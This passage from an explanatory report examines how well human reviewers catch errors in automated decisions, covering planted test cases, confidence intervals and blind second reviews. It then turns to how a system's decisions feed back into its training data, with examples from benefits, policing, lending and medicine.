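Some reviewers do notice when a system goes wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners see a computed risk score when they decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the tool display some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The tool was older and simpler, and the faults were not randomly assigned, but the decisions were real. The screeners could also compare the score with what the caller had told them.

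*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent success. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking each debt case against more than a dozen requirements. The researchers found that 4% of 188 judgments the court had granted should have been refused outright. They built an assistant that uses a language model to judge whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passages in the file that it relies on.

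After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, either with or without the assistant. Those with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

The students had up to ten minutes per case, more than court staff get, and worked from an explicit checklist. Only 11 of the reviewed cases had defects that should have blocked the judgment. Students caught nine of these with the assistant and eight without it.

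These results are compatible with the radiologists' failures. The court assistant was right in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement. People who use a system that reliable can become more accurate overall even if they become worse at the cases it gets wrong. An agency deciding whether to buy such a tool should look at average accuracy, but an agency that presents its reviewers as a safeguard against the tool's errors needs to know how often they catch those errors.

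### Remedies, compared by evidence

One remedy is to make reviewers reach their own decision before they see the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before they accepted advice. As a group, these measures reduced over-reliance compared with explaining the advice alone, but people liked them less.

Reviewers who decide first can still accept a system's errors. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), experts scored teaching videos before seeing an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had deliberately falsified. The experts disagreed with fewer than half of the false scores. No comparison group saw the AI's scores from the start, so the study cannot show how much scoring first helped. Deciding first also takes time, because the benefits reviewer would have to read every file in full, even when the flag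 is plainly right.

Warnings take less effort, but the evidence for them is mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify images of fictitious tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions after reading that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than after reading that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements are equivalent. A general warning about errors and bias also helped.

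But in their third experiment, people with the AI's help still made more errors than people who classified the samples alone. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, also cites a study in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. An agency should tell reviewers how often its flags are wrong, since that costs almost nothing, but should not expect this to be enough.

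Explanations that only describe how the system reached its output have the weakest record. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, others in which they increased it, and a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that found no significant effect on the performance of people and AI together. Worledge and colleagues, however, cite evidence that over-reliance can fall when an explanation lets people check the output against a source, and they designed the court assistant's quotations for that purpose.

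For the cleaner's reviewer, "high income in March" is an explanation of the first kind, because it restates the mistake in a way that sounds reasonable. A link that opened the payslip at the pay period would let the reviewer see the mistake in a few seconds. On present evidence, quick access to the source documents is the best use of a small budget, though the court study tested the assistant only as a whole, not with and without quotations.

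Agencies could also recruit reviewers who are sceptical of AI. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who disliked AI and automation were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also changed more correct ones. Fewer than half of the participants had completed the attitude survey. Because attitudes can't be assigned at random, the result doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would make them more accurate.

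### Why an override rate is not a test

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers replace, is the easiest figure to collect, but it can be the same for good and bad review. Suppose two reviewers at the invented agency each handle a full year's 6,000 flags, half of them wrong. Reviewer A clears 1,500 flags after finding good evidence that the claimants are eligible. Reviewer B clears every fourth flag without opening the file. Both have an override rate of 25%.

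| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong flags cleared | 1,500 | 750 |
| Right flags cleared | 0 | 750 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 25% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 25% |
| Wrong suspensions remaining | 1,500 | 2,250 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Where *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, the three rates are related as follows:

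override rate = *w* × catch rate + (1 − *w*) × false alarm rate

When half of the flags are wrong, an override rate of 25% is consistent with any catch rate and false alarm rate that add up to 50%, so the agency cannot work out either one from the override rate alone. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by copying reviewer B.

The gap between the two rates is more informative. Reviewer B's rates are equal, as they will be on average for anyone who ignores the evidence when clearing flags. To measure the rates, the agency needs some cases where it already knows the right answer.

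### Planting known errors

The usual method is to put such cases into the reviewers' queue without marking them. In the *EduPanel* study, for example, 12 experts scored 12 teaching videos on 10 aspects each, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasoning for each aspect, and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

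The researchers altered 34 scores, then discarded 8 that did not make a fair test, for example because the experts' own scores showed no clear consensus. They compared the remaining 26 planted errors with 80 unaltered scores that were within a point of the reference answer. They counted an error as caught if an expert rated their agreement at 1 or 2. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised a false alarm on 10% of the unaltered scores.

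The experts in this study caught larger errors more often, from 29% of scores two points off to 55% of scores four points off. They caught 40% of the scores that were too low and 51% of those that were too high. This difference is in the same direction as Goulas and colleagues' finding on harsh grades, but it is based on 17 errors of one kind and 9 of the other.

"Caught" here means that an expert disagreed with the AI, not that the expert overturned a decision. The experts had already given their own scores, and the right response to a false AI score was often to leave their own unchanged. They revised only 21% of their scores on the planted errors, but the study does not show how often they would have overruled the AI if its score had been about to take effect. A benefits agency should count an error as caught only if the reviewer clears the flag.

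The table applies the study's two rates to the invented agency, assuming that reviewers clear every flag they disagree with.

| Invented agency, flags per year | Flags | Cleared by reviewers | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags (eligible claimants) | 3,000 | 1,320 | 1,680 |
| Right flags (ineligible claimants) | 3,000 | 300 | 2,700 |
| Total | 6,000 | 1,620 | 4,380 |

The review would prevent 1,320 wrong suspensions, but the agency would also pay 300 ineligible claims. Another 1,680 wrong suspensions would remain, making up 38% of all the agency's suspensions. The agency's managers have to decide whether this is acceptable, and they could not have judged that from the 27% override rate.

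The test result depends on which errors the agency plants. Beck and colleagues would have measured a catch rate of 82% if they had used only confused digits, and 31% if they had used only misapplied definitions. The agency should therefore use successful appeals and random audits to copy the errors its model makes, in about the same proportions. A test using mistyped birth dates would not measure how well reviewers catch double payroll payments. The agency also needs to plant flags that it knows to be right. Otherwise it cannot measure false alarms, and a reviewer who clears everything will get a perfect score.

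Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. At the invented agency, half of all flags are already wrong, so a few more will not stand out. But suppose that only 3% of flags were wrong, and the agency made one case in ten a planted error. Reviewers would then see errors about four times as often as usual, which might make them more alert. Spreading a small number of planted cases over several months reduces this problem, but the results take longer to arrive.

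### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose that the agency plants 50 wrong flags and its reviewers clear 22 of them. The observed catch rate is 44%, but another 50 cases would probably have given a different number. The Wilson score formula gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.44), *n* is the number of planted errors (50), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from roughly 31% to 58%. With the agency's 3,000 wrong flags, about 1,260 to 2,070 wrong suspensions could remain.

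With 200 planted errors and the same observed rate, the interval would narrow to about 37% to 51%. Halving the interval's width requires about four times as many cases. At 15 minutes each, 50 planted cases take 12.5 hours of reviewers' time and 200 take 50 hours, out of a yearly budget of 1,500 hours. An agency has time for the larger test, especially if it spreads the cases over the year.

Small tests are particularly bad at comparing individuals. If one reviewer catches 22 of 50 errors and a colleague catches 27, chance could easily explain the difference, and a manager who rewards one and disciplines the other is probably responding to noise. The discipline also brings back the penalty that makes reviewers cautious.

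The formula assumes that each planted case provides separate information. If ten reviewers all see the same five planted claims, the agency has 50 decisions but has tested only five kinds of difficulty. Similarly, the 312 ratings of planted errors in the *EduPanel* study cover only 26 errors in 12 videos. The study accounts for this by resampling whole videos to calculate its confidence intervals.

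### Blind second reviews

Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find others, the agency can pick real flags at random and have a second person decide those cases from the original documents, without seeing the score, the flag or the first reviewer's decision. The sample should include both confirmed and cleared flags. If it included only cleared ones, reviewers would learn that nobody checks confirmations.

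The second reviewer must not see the model's score, because reviewers who have all seen the same suggestion can agree on the same mistake. Beck and colleagues make this point about studies that judge the quality of data labels by how often people agree on them. Hiding the score during the review may not be enough. In earlier work that Vicente and Matute describe, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it, so the agency would do better to choose second reviewers who do not normally work with the model.

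Disagreement between two reviewers doesn't show which of them is wrong. In Worledge and colleagues' court study, trained law students prepared the correct answers, working independently from detailed guidelines and spending an average of 14 minutes per case. For the five requirements where they found any defects, they still agreed on only 88% to 97% of cases. The researchers therefore collected three independent answers for each case and used the majority answer.

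Agreement does not prove correctness either. One of the *EduPanel* videos placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they scored it blind, while the AI correctly flagged the error. When a fact would settle a case, the agency should find it out, for instance by phoning the cleaner's employer, because a third opinion based on the same misleading payroll report would add little.

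The agency can use the two methods to check each other. With a catch rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 10%, about 38% of confirmed flags should be wrong. Second reviewers who spend an hour on each of 200 randomly chosen confirmed flags should then find about 77 errors, provided that they judge the cases correctly. If they find 110, the planted errors were probably easier to catch than the real ones, and the measured catch rate is too high.

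### Keeping planted cases away from real people

The experts in the *EduPanel* study were scoring videos, so a missed error hurt nobody. At a benefits agency, a reviewer who misses a planted error approves a wrong suspension. The agency therefore should not show a false flag on a live claim and rely on somebody to correct the outcome later, because an eligible claimant would lose their income if that person is ill or the note about the test goes missing.

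The safer method is to build planted cases from closed files for which investigators have established the right answer. Staff change the names, dates and other identifying details, and attach the case to a test account with no claimant and no payment behind it. The case looks like any other to the reviewer. Whatever the reviewer decides, the payment system recognises the account number and blocks any payment suspension, letter or referral to the fraud team. This block should be automatic, and the agency should test it before the first planted case enters the queue.

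Good reviewers complicate the test because they look beyond the file. A reviewer who doubts a planted flag may phone the employer, and a real employer would get a call about someone who doesn't exist. The audit team can put its own phone number in the file and answer as the employer. Without some such arrangement, the test would penalise the reviewers who check properly.

After each round, the audit team should check the planted cases against the payment and correspondence records to confirm that none led to a payment or letter. It should also remove them from the agency's statistics and from any data used for retraining, where reviewers' decisions may serve as labels. Each planted case takes 15 minutes of reviewer time away from real claimants. The agency can avoid this by adding the test hours to the review budget.

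Reviewers should know that the agency plants test cases, even if they don't know which ones or when. After each round, the agency should show them what they missed and the document that would have revealed it. If most of them missed the double payroll date, putting the pay period on the first screen will probably help much more than telling them to be more careful.

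## How a system's decisions return as training data and enlarge its errors

The cleaner's mistaken suspension went into the files that engineers use to train the next model and judge the current one. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the data that people later use to train or judge it.

Decisions get back into the data by four routes, which can operate together:

| Route | What happens to the data | At the invented agency |
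|---|---|---|
| Selective labels | Outcomes are known only for the cases the system chose to approve, inspect or treat | Nobody checks the 94,000 unflagged claims |
| Skewed sampling | Some groups supply more records because the system sends more inspectors to them | Investigators visit the towns with the most recorded fraud, and so record more there |
| Changed outcomes | The decision alters what happens to the person | A claimant whose payment stops cannot afford the fare to a compulsory appointment, and loses her eligibility by missing it |
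| Biased decisions stored as truth | The file treats a reviewer's judgement as a fact | The cleaner's file contains the word "ineligible" |

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, also describes loops in which people adapt to the model. For example, a patient who knows that a "high-risk" rating brings extra care may exaggerate their symptoms.

### What the agency's files record

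With the catch rate of 44% and false alarm rate of 10% from the *EduPanel* test, the agency records 4,380 suspended claims as ineligible, although 1,680 of them (38%) are eligible. It also records 2,300 ineligible claims as eligible, of which the model missed 2,000 and reviewers wrongly cleared 300. If the agency judges its model against these files, the model will look more accurate than it is.

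| | According to the files | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible claims | 4,380 | 5,000 |
| Share of the 6,000 flags that were right | 73% | 50% |
| Share of ineligible claims that the model flagged | 100% | 60% |

The 100% figure is an artefact, because the agency records a claim as ineligible only after the model has flagged it, so no missed claim can appear in its files as ineligible. The count of ineligible claims is only 12% too low, so a manager who compared it with an outside estimate of fraud might not notice anything wrong.

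Retraining on these files preserves the mistakes. Suppose 500 eligible claimants received two months' wages on one date, as the cleaner did, and the model flagged all of them. Reviewers would clear 220 and confirm 280. The files would then list 56% of the people with this payroll pattern as ineligible, although all of them were eligible. Every unflagged claim is listed as eligible. The new model will probably rank the double payments well above most other claims, so they could be flagged again if the agency still flags the 6,000 claims with the highest scores.

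### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its main example of this problem, called selective labels. It also cites research in which testing credit models on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of their accuracy and fairness for all applicants. A closely related problem arises in medicine when only patients selected for a definitive test have a confirmed diagnosis. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), researchers have long studied it as "verification bias".

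The lender knows that it has no outcomes for the people it refused. But the hypothetical agency records every unflagged claim as eligible, so its engineers cannot tell whether anyone checked a claim with that label.

More data from accepted cases may not help. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that one round of retraining on accepted cases alone can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows. This can happen even if the model's predictions don't change anything in the world.

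The proof uses a population in which everyone has the good outcome, which in lending would mean that every applicant repays. One group contains 90% of applicants, and a smaller group contains the rest. The model's single adjustable number sets how strongly it favours the smaller group. Training on data from everyone would set that number to zero. But if the lender starts with a model that favours the smaller group even slightly, it accepts only that group. All of its members repay, and retraining on their repayments raises the number to its maximum. The model now rejects the other 90% of applicants with high confidence, although they would all have repaid.

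This is a deliberately extreme case, since the model has no way to favour the large group and the lender never accepts anyone below its threshold. But the mechanism is general, because a lender that never tests its refusals collects no evidence against them.

### Reviewers' decisions stored as facts

The word "ineligible" in the cleaner's file records a conclusion that a reviewer drew from a misleading payroll report, not an event such as a missed loan repayment. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, advises people who document a dataset to highlight labels that individuals assigned at their own discretion, because such labels carry a high risk of bias.

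A model trained on these labels reproduces the errors reviewers tend to make. A model trained on the Greek teachers' final grades, for example, would reproduce about half of the original error in the harsh grades, and nothing in the data would mark it as an error.

Stored decisions can influence new ones even without retraining. Some organisations show a language model similar past cases when it decides claims, to keep its decisions consistent. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave models a written policy, a request and three past cases, and told them to decide by applying the policy. They used 65 requests that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had approved on some tries and denied on others when it saw no past cases.

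Changing only the recorded decisions on the past cases, from "deny" to "approve", raised that model's approval rate by 42 percentage points. The same change raised the approval rate of a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 33 points. Without past cases, Luna had decided 45 of the requests the same way all six times. Its approval rate on those requests still rose by 27 points, so the effect is not limited to borderline requests.

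The effect depends on how closely the past cases resemble the new request. In a separate run with DeepSeek, it was 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but only 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. A good retrieval system finds the closest matches, which are the cases where an old mistake has the most influence. If the agency used such a system, the cleaner's wrong suspension could affect a colleague's claim the next day.

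### Patrols that follow their own records

Skewed sampling can exaggerate a real difference between groups even if every record is true. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two districts each day. The officer's chance of visiting a district equals that district's share of past recorded incidents, and each incident the officer discovers there adds to the district's record.

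An invented example of the model tracks average outcomes. A patrol has a 12% chance of discovering an incident in North district and a 10% chance in South district. Each district starts with 10 records, and in each round the police divide 100 patrols in proportion to the districts' records. If they divided patrols in proportion to the true rates instead, North would get 12/22 of them, or 54.5%.

| Round | Patrols, North / South | New records, North / South | North's share of all records afterwards |
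|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 6.0 / 5.0 | 51.6% |
| 2 | 51.6 / 48.4 | 6.2 / 4.8 | 52.8% |
| 3 | 52.8 / 47.2 | 6.3 / 4.7 | 53.7% |
| 4 | 53.7 / 46.3 | 6.4 / 4.6 | 54.5% |
| 5 | 54.5 / 45.5 | 6.5 / 4.5 | 55.2% |
| 10 | 57.1 / 42.9 | 6.9 / 4.3 | 57.5% |

After four rounds the shares are almost exactly right, but they keep changing. North now gets 54.5% of the patrols, and each patrol there also finds more, so about 59% of the new records come from North. Those records raise its share again, to about 66% after 100 rounds and 75% after 1,000, and it keeps rising toward 100%.

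Ensign and colleagues prove that the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with the higher rate, even if the rates are as close as 10% and 11%. If the rates are equal, each district's final share of patrols depends on chance and on the starting records, so two identical districts can end up with permanently different policing. The researchers also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using past incident records and estimates of drug use. By those estimates, one district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share in the simulation moved towards 100%.

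Residents' reports of incidents do not depend on where officers go, so they weaken the loop. If these reports carry half the weight in the invented example, the researchers' formula gives North a final share of 56.8%, which is closer to the true share but still too high.

Their correction gives less weight to a record the more likely the police were to find it. Suppose North gets 60 patrols and South gets 40. The patrols discover 7.2 incidents in North and 4 in South, so North supplies 64% of the new records. Under the correction, the police keep each North record with a probability of 40% and each South record with a probability of 60%. That leaves an average of 2.88 records from North and 2.4 from South, which gives North the correct share of 54.5%. Dividing each district's records by its number of patrols gives the same share without discarding any records.

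The correction changes only the program's input data, so a police force could apply it to software it had bought and could not modify. In the researchers' simulations of PredPol, a commercial patrol-planning program, the corrected predictions fluctuated around the right shares.

But the correction assumes that officers discover incidents in proportion to the true rates. If officers in North record behaviour that officers in South ignore, dividing by the number of patrols leaves that bias in place. The correction also cannot help a district that gets no patrols, because the district has no records to reweight.

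### Predictions that change the outcome

In the patrol model, the underlying incident rate does not depend on where the officer goes. Other predictions affect the outcome they predict. A bank that rates a customer as risky may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make the customer more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls such predictions "performative".

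Ordinary machine learning looks for the model that makes the smallest errors on a fixed population. Here the population depends on the model. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the cases and outcomes that follow once an organisation uses that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on a case z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ*)

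θ* fits the outcomes it causes at least as well as any other model does, so retraining on those outcomes returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues also work out when repeated retraining reaches such a point. The population must respond gradually, so that a small change in the model causes a limited change in outcomes, and ε measures this sensitivity. The error function must be strongly curved, with a curvature of at least γ, so that it has one clear minimum. It must also be smooth, which means that its slope changes no faster than a rate *k*. Retraining then converges on a single stable model if

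ε < γ / *k*

Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most ε*k*/γ. If any one of the three conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

A stable model does not necessarily have the smallest errors. In one example from "Performative Prediction", a feature shifts the odds of a coin toss, and the prediction shifts them further. Suppose the feature alone moves the chance of heads 10 percentage points away from even, and each predicted point adds another 0.3 points. The stable model predicts a shift of 14.3 points, which matches the actual shift.

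The model with the smallest average squared error predicts a shift of 25 points, but the actual shift is 17.5. Its error is 0.225 instead of 0.230 because it makes the coin less random and therefore easier to predict. If a lender's predictions worked the same way, minimising error could favour a model that made customers' behaviour more predictable, even if that behaviour was default.

### Retraining one prediction

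The dynamics are easiest to follow with a single prediction. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, splits the average outcome into a part that does not depend on the model and a part that is proportional to the model's current prediction. With squared error, each round of retraining gives

next prediction = (*s* + *b* × current prediction) / (1 + *d*)

Here *s* is the part that does not depend on the model, and *b* is the feedback strength, meaning how much of the deployed model's prediction reappears in the outcomes recorded afterwards. The last term, *d*, is a penalty that engineers can add in training to pull predictions towards zero.

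In an invented group of claimants with irregular wages, 2% are ineligible, so *s* = 0.02. If *b* = 0.8, raising the group's predicted rate of ineligibility by 10 points raises its recorded rate by 8 points, because more flags lead to more wrong suspensions on file. The first model correctly predicts 0.02.

| Model | *b* = 0.8, *d* = 0 | *b* = 1.1, *d* = 0 | *b* = 1.1, *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
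| First | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Second | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| Third | 0.0488 | 0.0662 | 0.0339 |
| Tenth | 0.089 | 0.319 | 0.048 |
| In the long run | 0.10 | grows without limit | 0.05 |

With *b* = 0.8, each prediction is 80% of the previous model's plus the group's 2%, so the predictions approach *s*/(1 − *b*), or 0.10. With *b* = 1.1, each prediction is more than the previous one by a growing amount, without limit. The 19th predicted probability would exceed 1, so a real system must depart from the formula before then, perhaps because it is already suspending nearly everyone in the group.

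Predictions settle only if *b* lies between −(1 + *d*) and 1 + *d*. For a single prediction without a penalty, this matches Perdomo and colleagues' condition. With a penalty of 0.5, the prediction settles even at a feedback strength of 1.1, reaching *s*/(1 + *d* − *b*), or 0.05.

None of these long-run values is the true 2%. Without the penalty, at *b* = 0.8, the model predicts 10% and the files also show 10%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated when checked against the files, even though its prediction is five times the true value. With the penalty, at *b* = 1.1, the model predicts 5% while the files show 7.5%. An engineer who saw that gap might remove the penalty to improve the fit, which would restart the runaway growth.

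The formula is also the same whether the extra 8 points come from false records or real events. At the agency, they come from eligible people with a false entry on file. At a bank, they could come from customers who defaulted because the bank charged them more. The bank's records would then be true, but it would be wrong to conclude that those customers would have defaulted on cheaper loans.

Hardt is more hopeful, concluding that the predictions stay in the right order even when their sizes are wrong. If *b* is 0.8 for everyone, a group with *s* = 0.01 settles at 0.05 and a group with *s* = 0.02 settles at 0.10, so the riskier group still ranks higher. A video site that only needs to rank its videos could therefore tolerate strong feedback.

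Predictions are sure to rank groups correctly only if feedback is equally strong for everyone. Hardt's analysis also covers feedback that varies between cases, where stable predictions need not be proportional to the underlying signal. Suppose salaried claimants have *s* = 0.03 but only *b* = 0.5, because their payslips are easy to check and reviewers clear more of the wrong flags. Their prediction settles at 0.06, below the 0.10 for claimants with irregular wages, although a larger share of salaried claimants is ineligible. An agency that ranked groups by prediction would first investigate the group with the lower rate of ineligibility.

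### Estimating feedback from three models

An organisation can't see *b* directly, but Hardt shows how to work it out from the predictions of three successive models, p₁, p₂ and p₃:

*b* = (1 + *d*) × (p₃ − p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)

*s* = (1 + *d*) × p₂ − *b* × p₁

In the example without a penalty, the predictions rise by 0.016 and then by 0.0128. The ratio of the second rise to the first is 0.8, and *s* is 0.036 − 0.016 = 0.02. The method recovers the true rate after two retrainings, long before the predictions settle, and it works even if they would never settle. For a model that makes many predictions, Hardt combines the changes in all of them into one estimate of *b*.

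The calculation assumes that only the model changes between rounds. Suppose the true share of ineligible claimants rises from 2% to 3% before the second retraining. The third prediction is then 0.0588 instead of 0.0488, and the estimate of *b* is 1.43. The agency would think it had a runaway loop, although *b* was still 0.8. If the true share fell to 1% instead, the estimate would be 0.18, and the agency would think it had almost no feedback. Hardt notes that once the environment drifts, the ratio no longer measures the feedback alone unless one knows something about how it drifts.

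The estimate is also less reliable for small groups. The formula describes population averages, but if the group had 1,000 claimants, chance alone would give a recorded rate of 3.6% a standard error of about 0.6 points, more than a third of the 1.6-point change in the denominator. An agency could use the estimate as a reason to investigate, but three models are too few to prove that a loop is harmless.

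### Accurate predictions that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. The centre trains a model on past records to predict six-month survival, and gives the treatment only to patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them low scores and they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

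Suppose a centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the first group, 60 patients survive six months with or without treatment. In the second, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. If the centre treats everyone, 100 patients survive. If it follows the model and stops treating fast-growing tumours, 80 survive.

Yet the model now looks more accurate by a common measure, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the harm to patients with fast-growing tumours has widened the gap between the two groups.

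A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. But if the centre responds by retraining, the new model predicts 20%, and the discrepancy disappears while the policy that caused the deaths continues. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, it has not changed patients' outcomes. Either their treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect.

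Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one, and do not show how often such harm occurs. They still show that accuracy after deployment is the wrong test of a model that guides treatment. The researchers recommend comparing patients' outcomes instead, ideally in a trial that gives the model to some caregivers and not to others.

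*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is retrained on the outcomes of decisions it influenced. The model gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient does not get it and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. If ECMO improved in the meantime, the hospital's data could not show the improvement, because no similar patient had received ECMO.

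Some patients would have died even with the treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. In both cases the record shows a low predicted chance of survival followed by a death without treatment, so doctors cannot tell from it which kind occurred. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This resembles the correction for patrols and has the same limit. If the hospital refuses ECMO to every patient of a certain kind, its refusals influence all of their outcomes, and no reweighting of those outcomes can reveal what the treatment would have done.

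### Predictions that defeat themselves

A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest road after a concert, and so many drivers take it that it becomes slow. The survey also describes US school districts that predict which students may fail to graduate, then give those students extra help so that the predictions turn out wrong.

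In Hardt's formula, *b* is negative in such cases. If it is below −1 and there is no penalty, each correction overshoots by more than the last. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome switches abruptly from 1 to 0 when the prediction reaches one half. Retraining then makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely, and every model becomes wrong once it is used.

The more effectively doctors act on a model's warnings, the less accurate the model can appear. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model warns that a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. In the hospital's statistics, the warning counts as a false alarm. A hospital that judged the model by accuracy alone might withdraw it.

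Retraining can remove the apparent error but leave a prediction that is easy to misread. Suppose 30% of a hospital's discharged patients would return within a month without help, and a prediction of high risk brings a follow-up visit that prevents some of these returns. If the visits lower the return rate by half the predicted risk (*s* = 0.30, *b* = −0.5), successive models predict 0.30, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.1875, and settle at 0.20. The final prediction is accurate, because 20% of patients do return, but it is the risk with follow-up visits in place. A manager who took it for the patients' underlying risk might cancel the visits to save money, and readmissions would go back up to 30%.

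## Finding and weakening the feedback loop

The hospital manager could avoid that mistake if the records showed which patients had received a follow-up visit. Anyone who suspects a feedback loop needs the same kind of information, so the first step is to mark where each outcome in the data came from. The next is to compare cases the system influenced with cases it did not, and to use the result to help choose a remedy.

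### Marking where each label came from

A label is the answer a training file gives for a case, such as "ineligible". An origin mark is the part of the case's lineage that records who or what produced the label, which model version had scored the case, and whether the person who decided it had seen the score. At the invented agency, 94,000 of a year's 100,000 labels would be marked "nobody checked" and the other 6,000 "reviewer, after a flag", so none is independent of the agency's model. Successful appeals would add a few independent labels, but people who appeal are probably not typical claimants.

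Marking a label as machine-made is much easier when the label is created than years later. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) mentions that Google researchers put a hidden signal, called a watermark, in their translation program's output because they feared training the program on its own translations from the web.

The input data may need to be marked too. Fybish and Susnjak also describe loops in which a decision changes a person's characteristics, which later enter the training data. If the cleaner takes on night shifts because her benefit has stopped, next year's payroll data will show a higher and less regular income, and the agency will have caused the pattern that makes her look suspicious.

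### Comparing influenced and uninfluenced cases

The agency cannot measure the flags' effect just by comparing what later happens to flagged and unflagged claimants. The model flagged people because they looked different, so the two groups would have different outcomes even if the flags had no effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, therefore propose assigning predictions by the equivalent of a coin toss. The two groups are then alike on average, and a statistical test can show whether the prediction itself changed the outcome.

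Assigning flags at random would put false flags on eligible people. The agency could run a less harmful test by hiding the flag and score on a random half of the flagged claims. Reviewers would still check all the flagged claims. The agency would also need to add some unflagged claims to the queue, because otherwise reviewers could guess that every claim in it had a flag. It would keep paying those added claims whatever the reviewers decided.

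Suppose that reviewers record 73% of claims as ineligible when they see the flag and 60% when they don't. The number of claims needed in each group to detect such a difference is roughly

*n* = 3.84 × (2*S* − *S*²) / (2*D*²)

where *S* is the sum of the two rates (1.33) and *D* is the difference between them (0.13). This gives about 101 claims per group. If the difference were only 2 points, at 73% and 71%, the agency would need about 3,900 per group, more than a year's flags can supply. The formula is also optimistic. It gives the size at which an average result just reaches the usual 5% significance threshold, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of finding the effect takes about twice as many claims.

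Even very large tests can miss small effects. Gower-Winter and Krempl used data from a fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as a prediction and found that it affected clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. When they repeated the test on random samples of 100,000 from the men's data, it detected the effect only 52% of the time.

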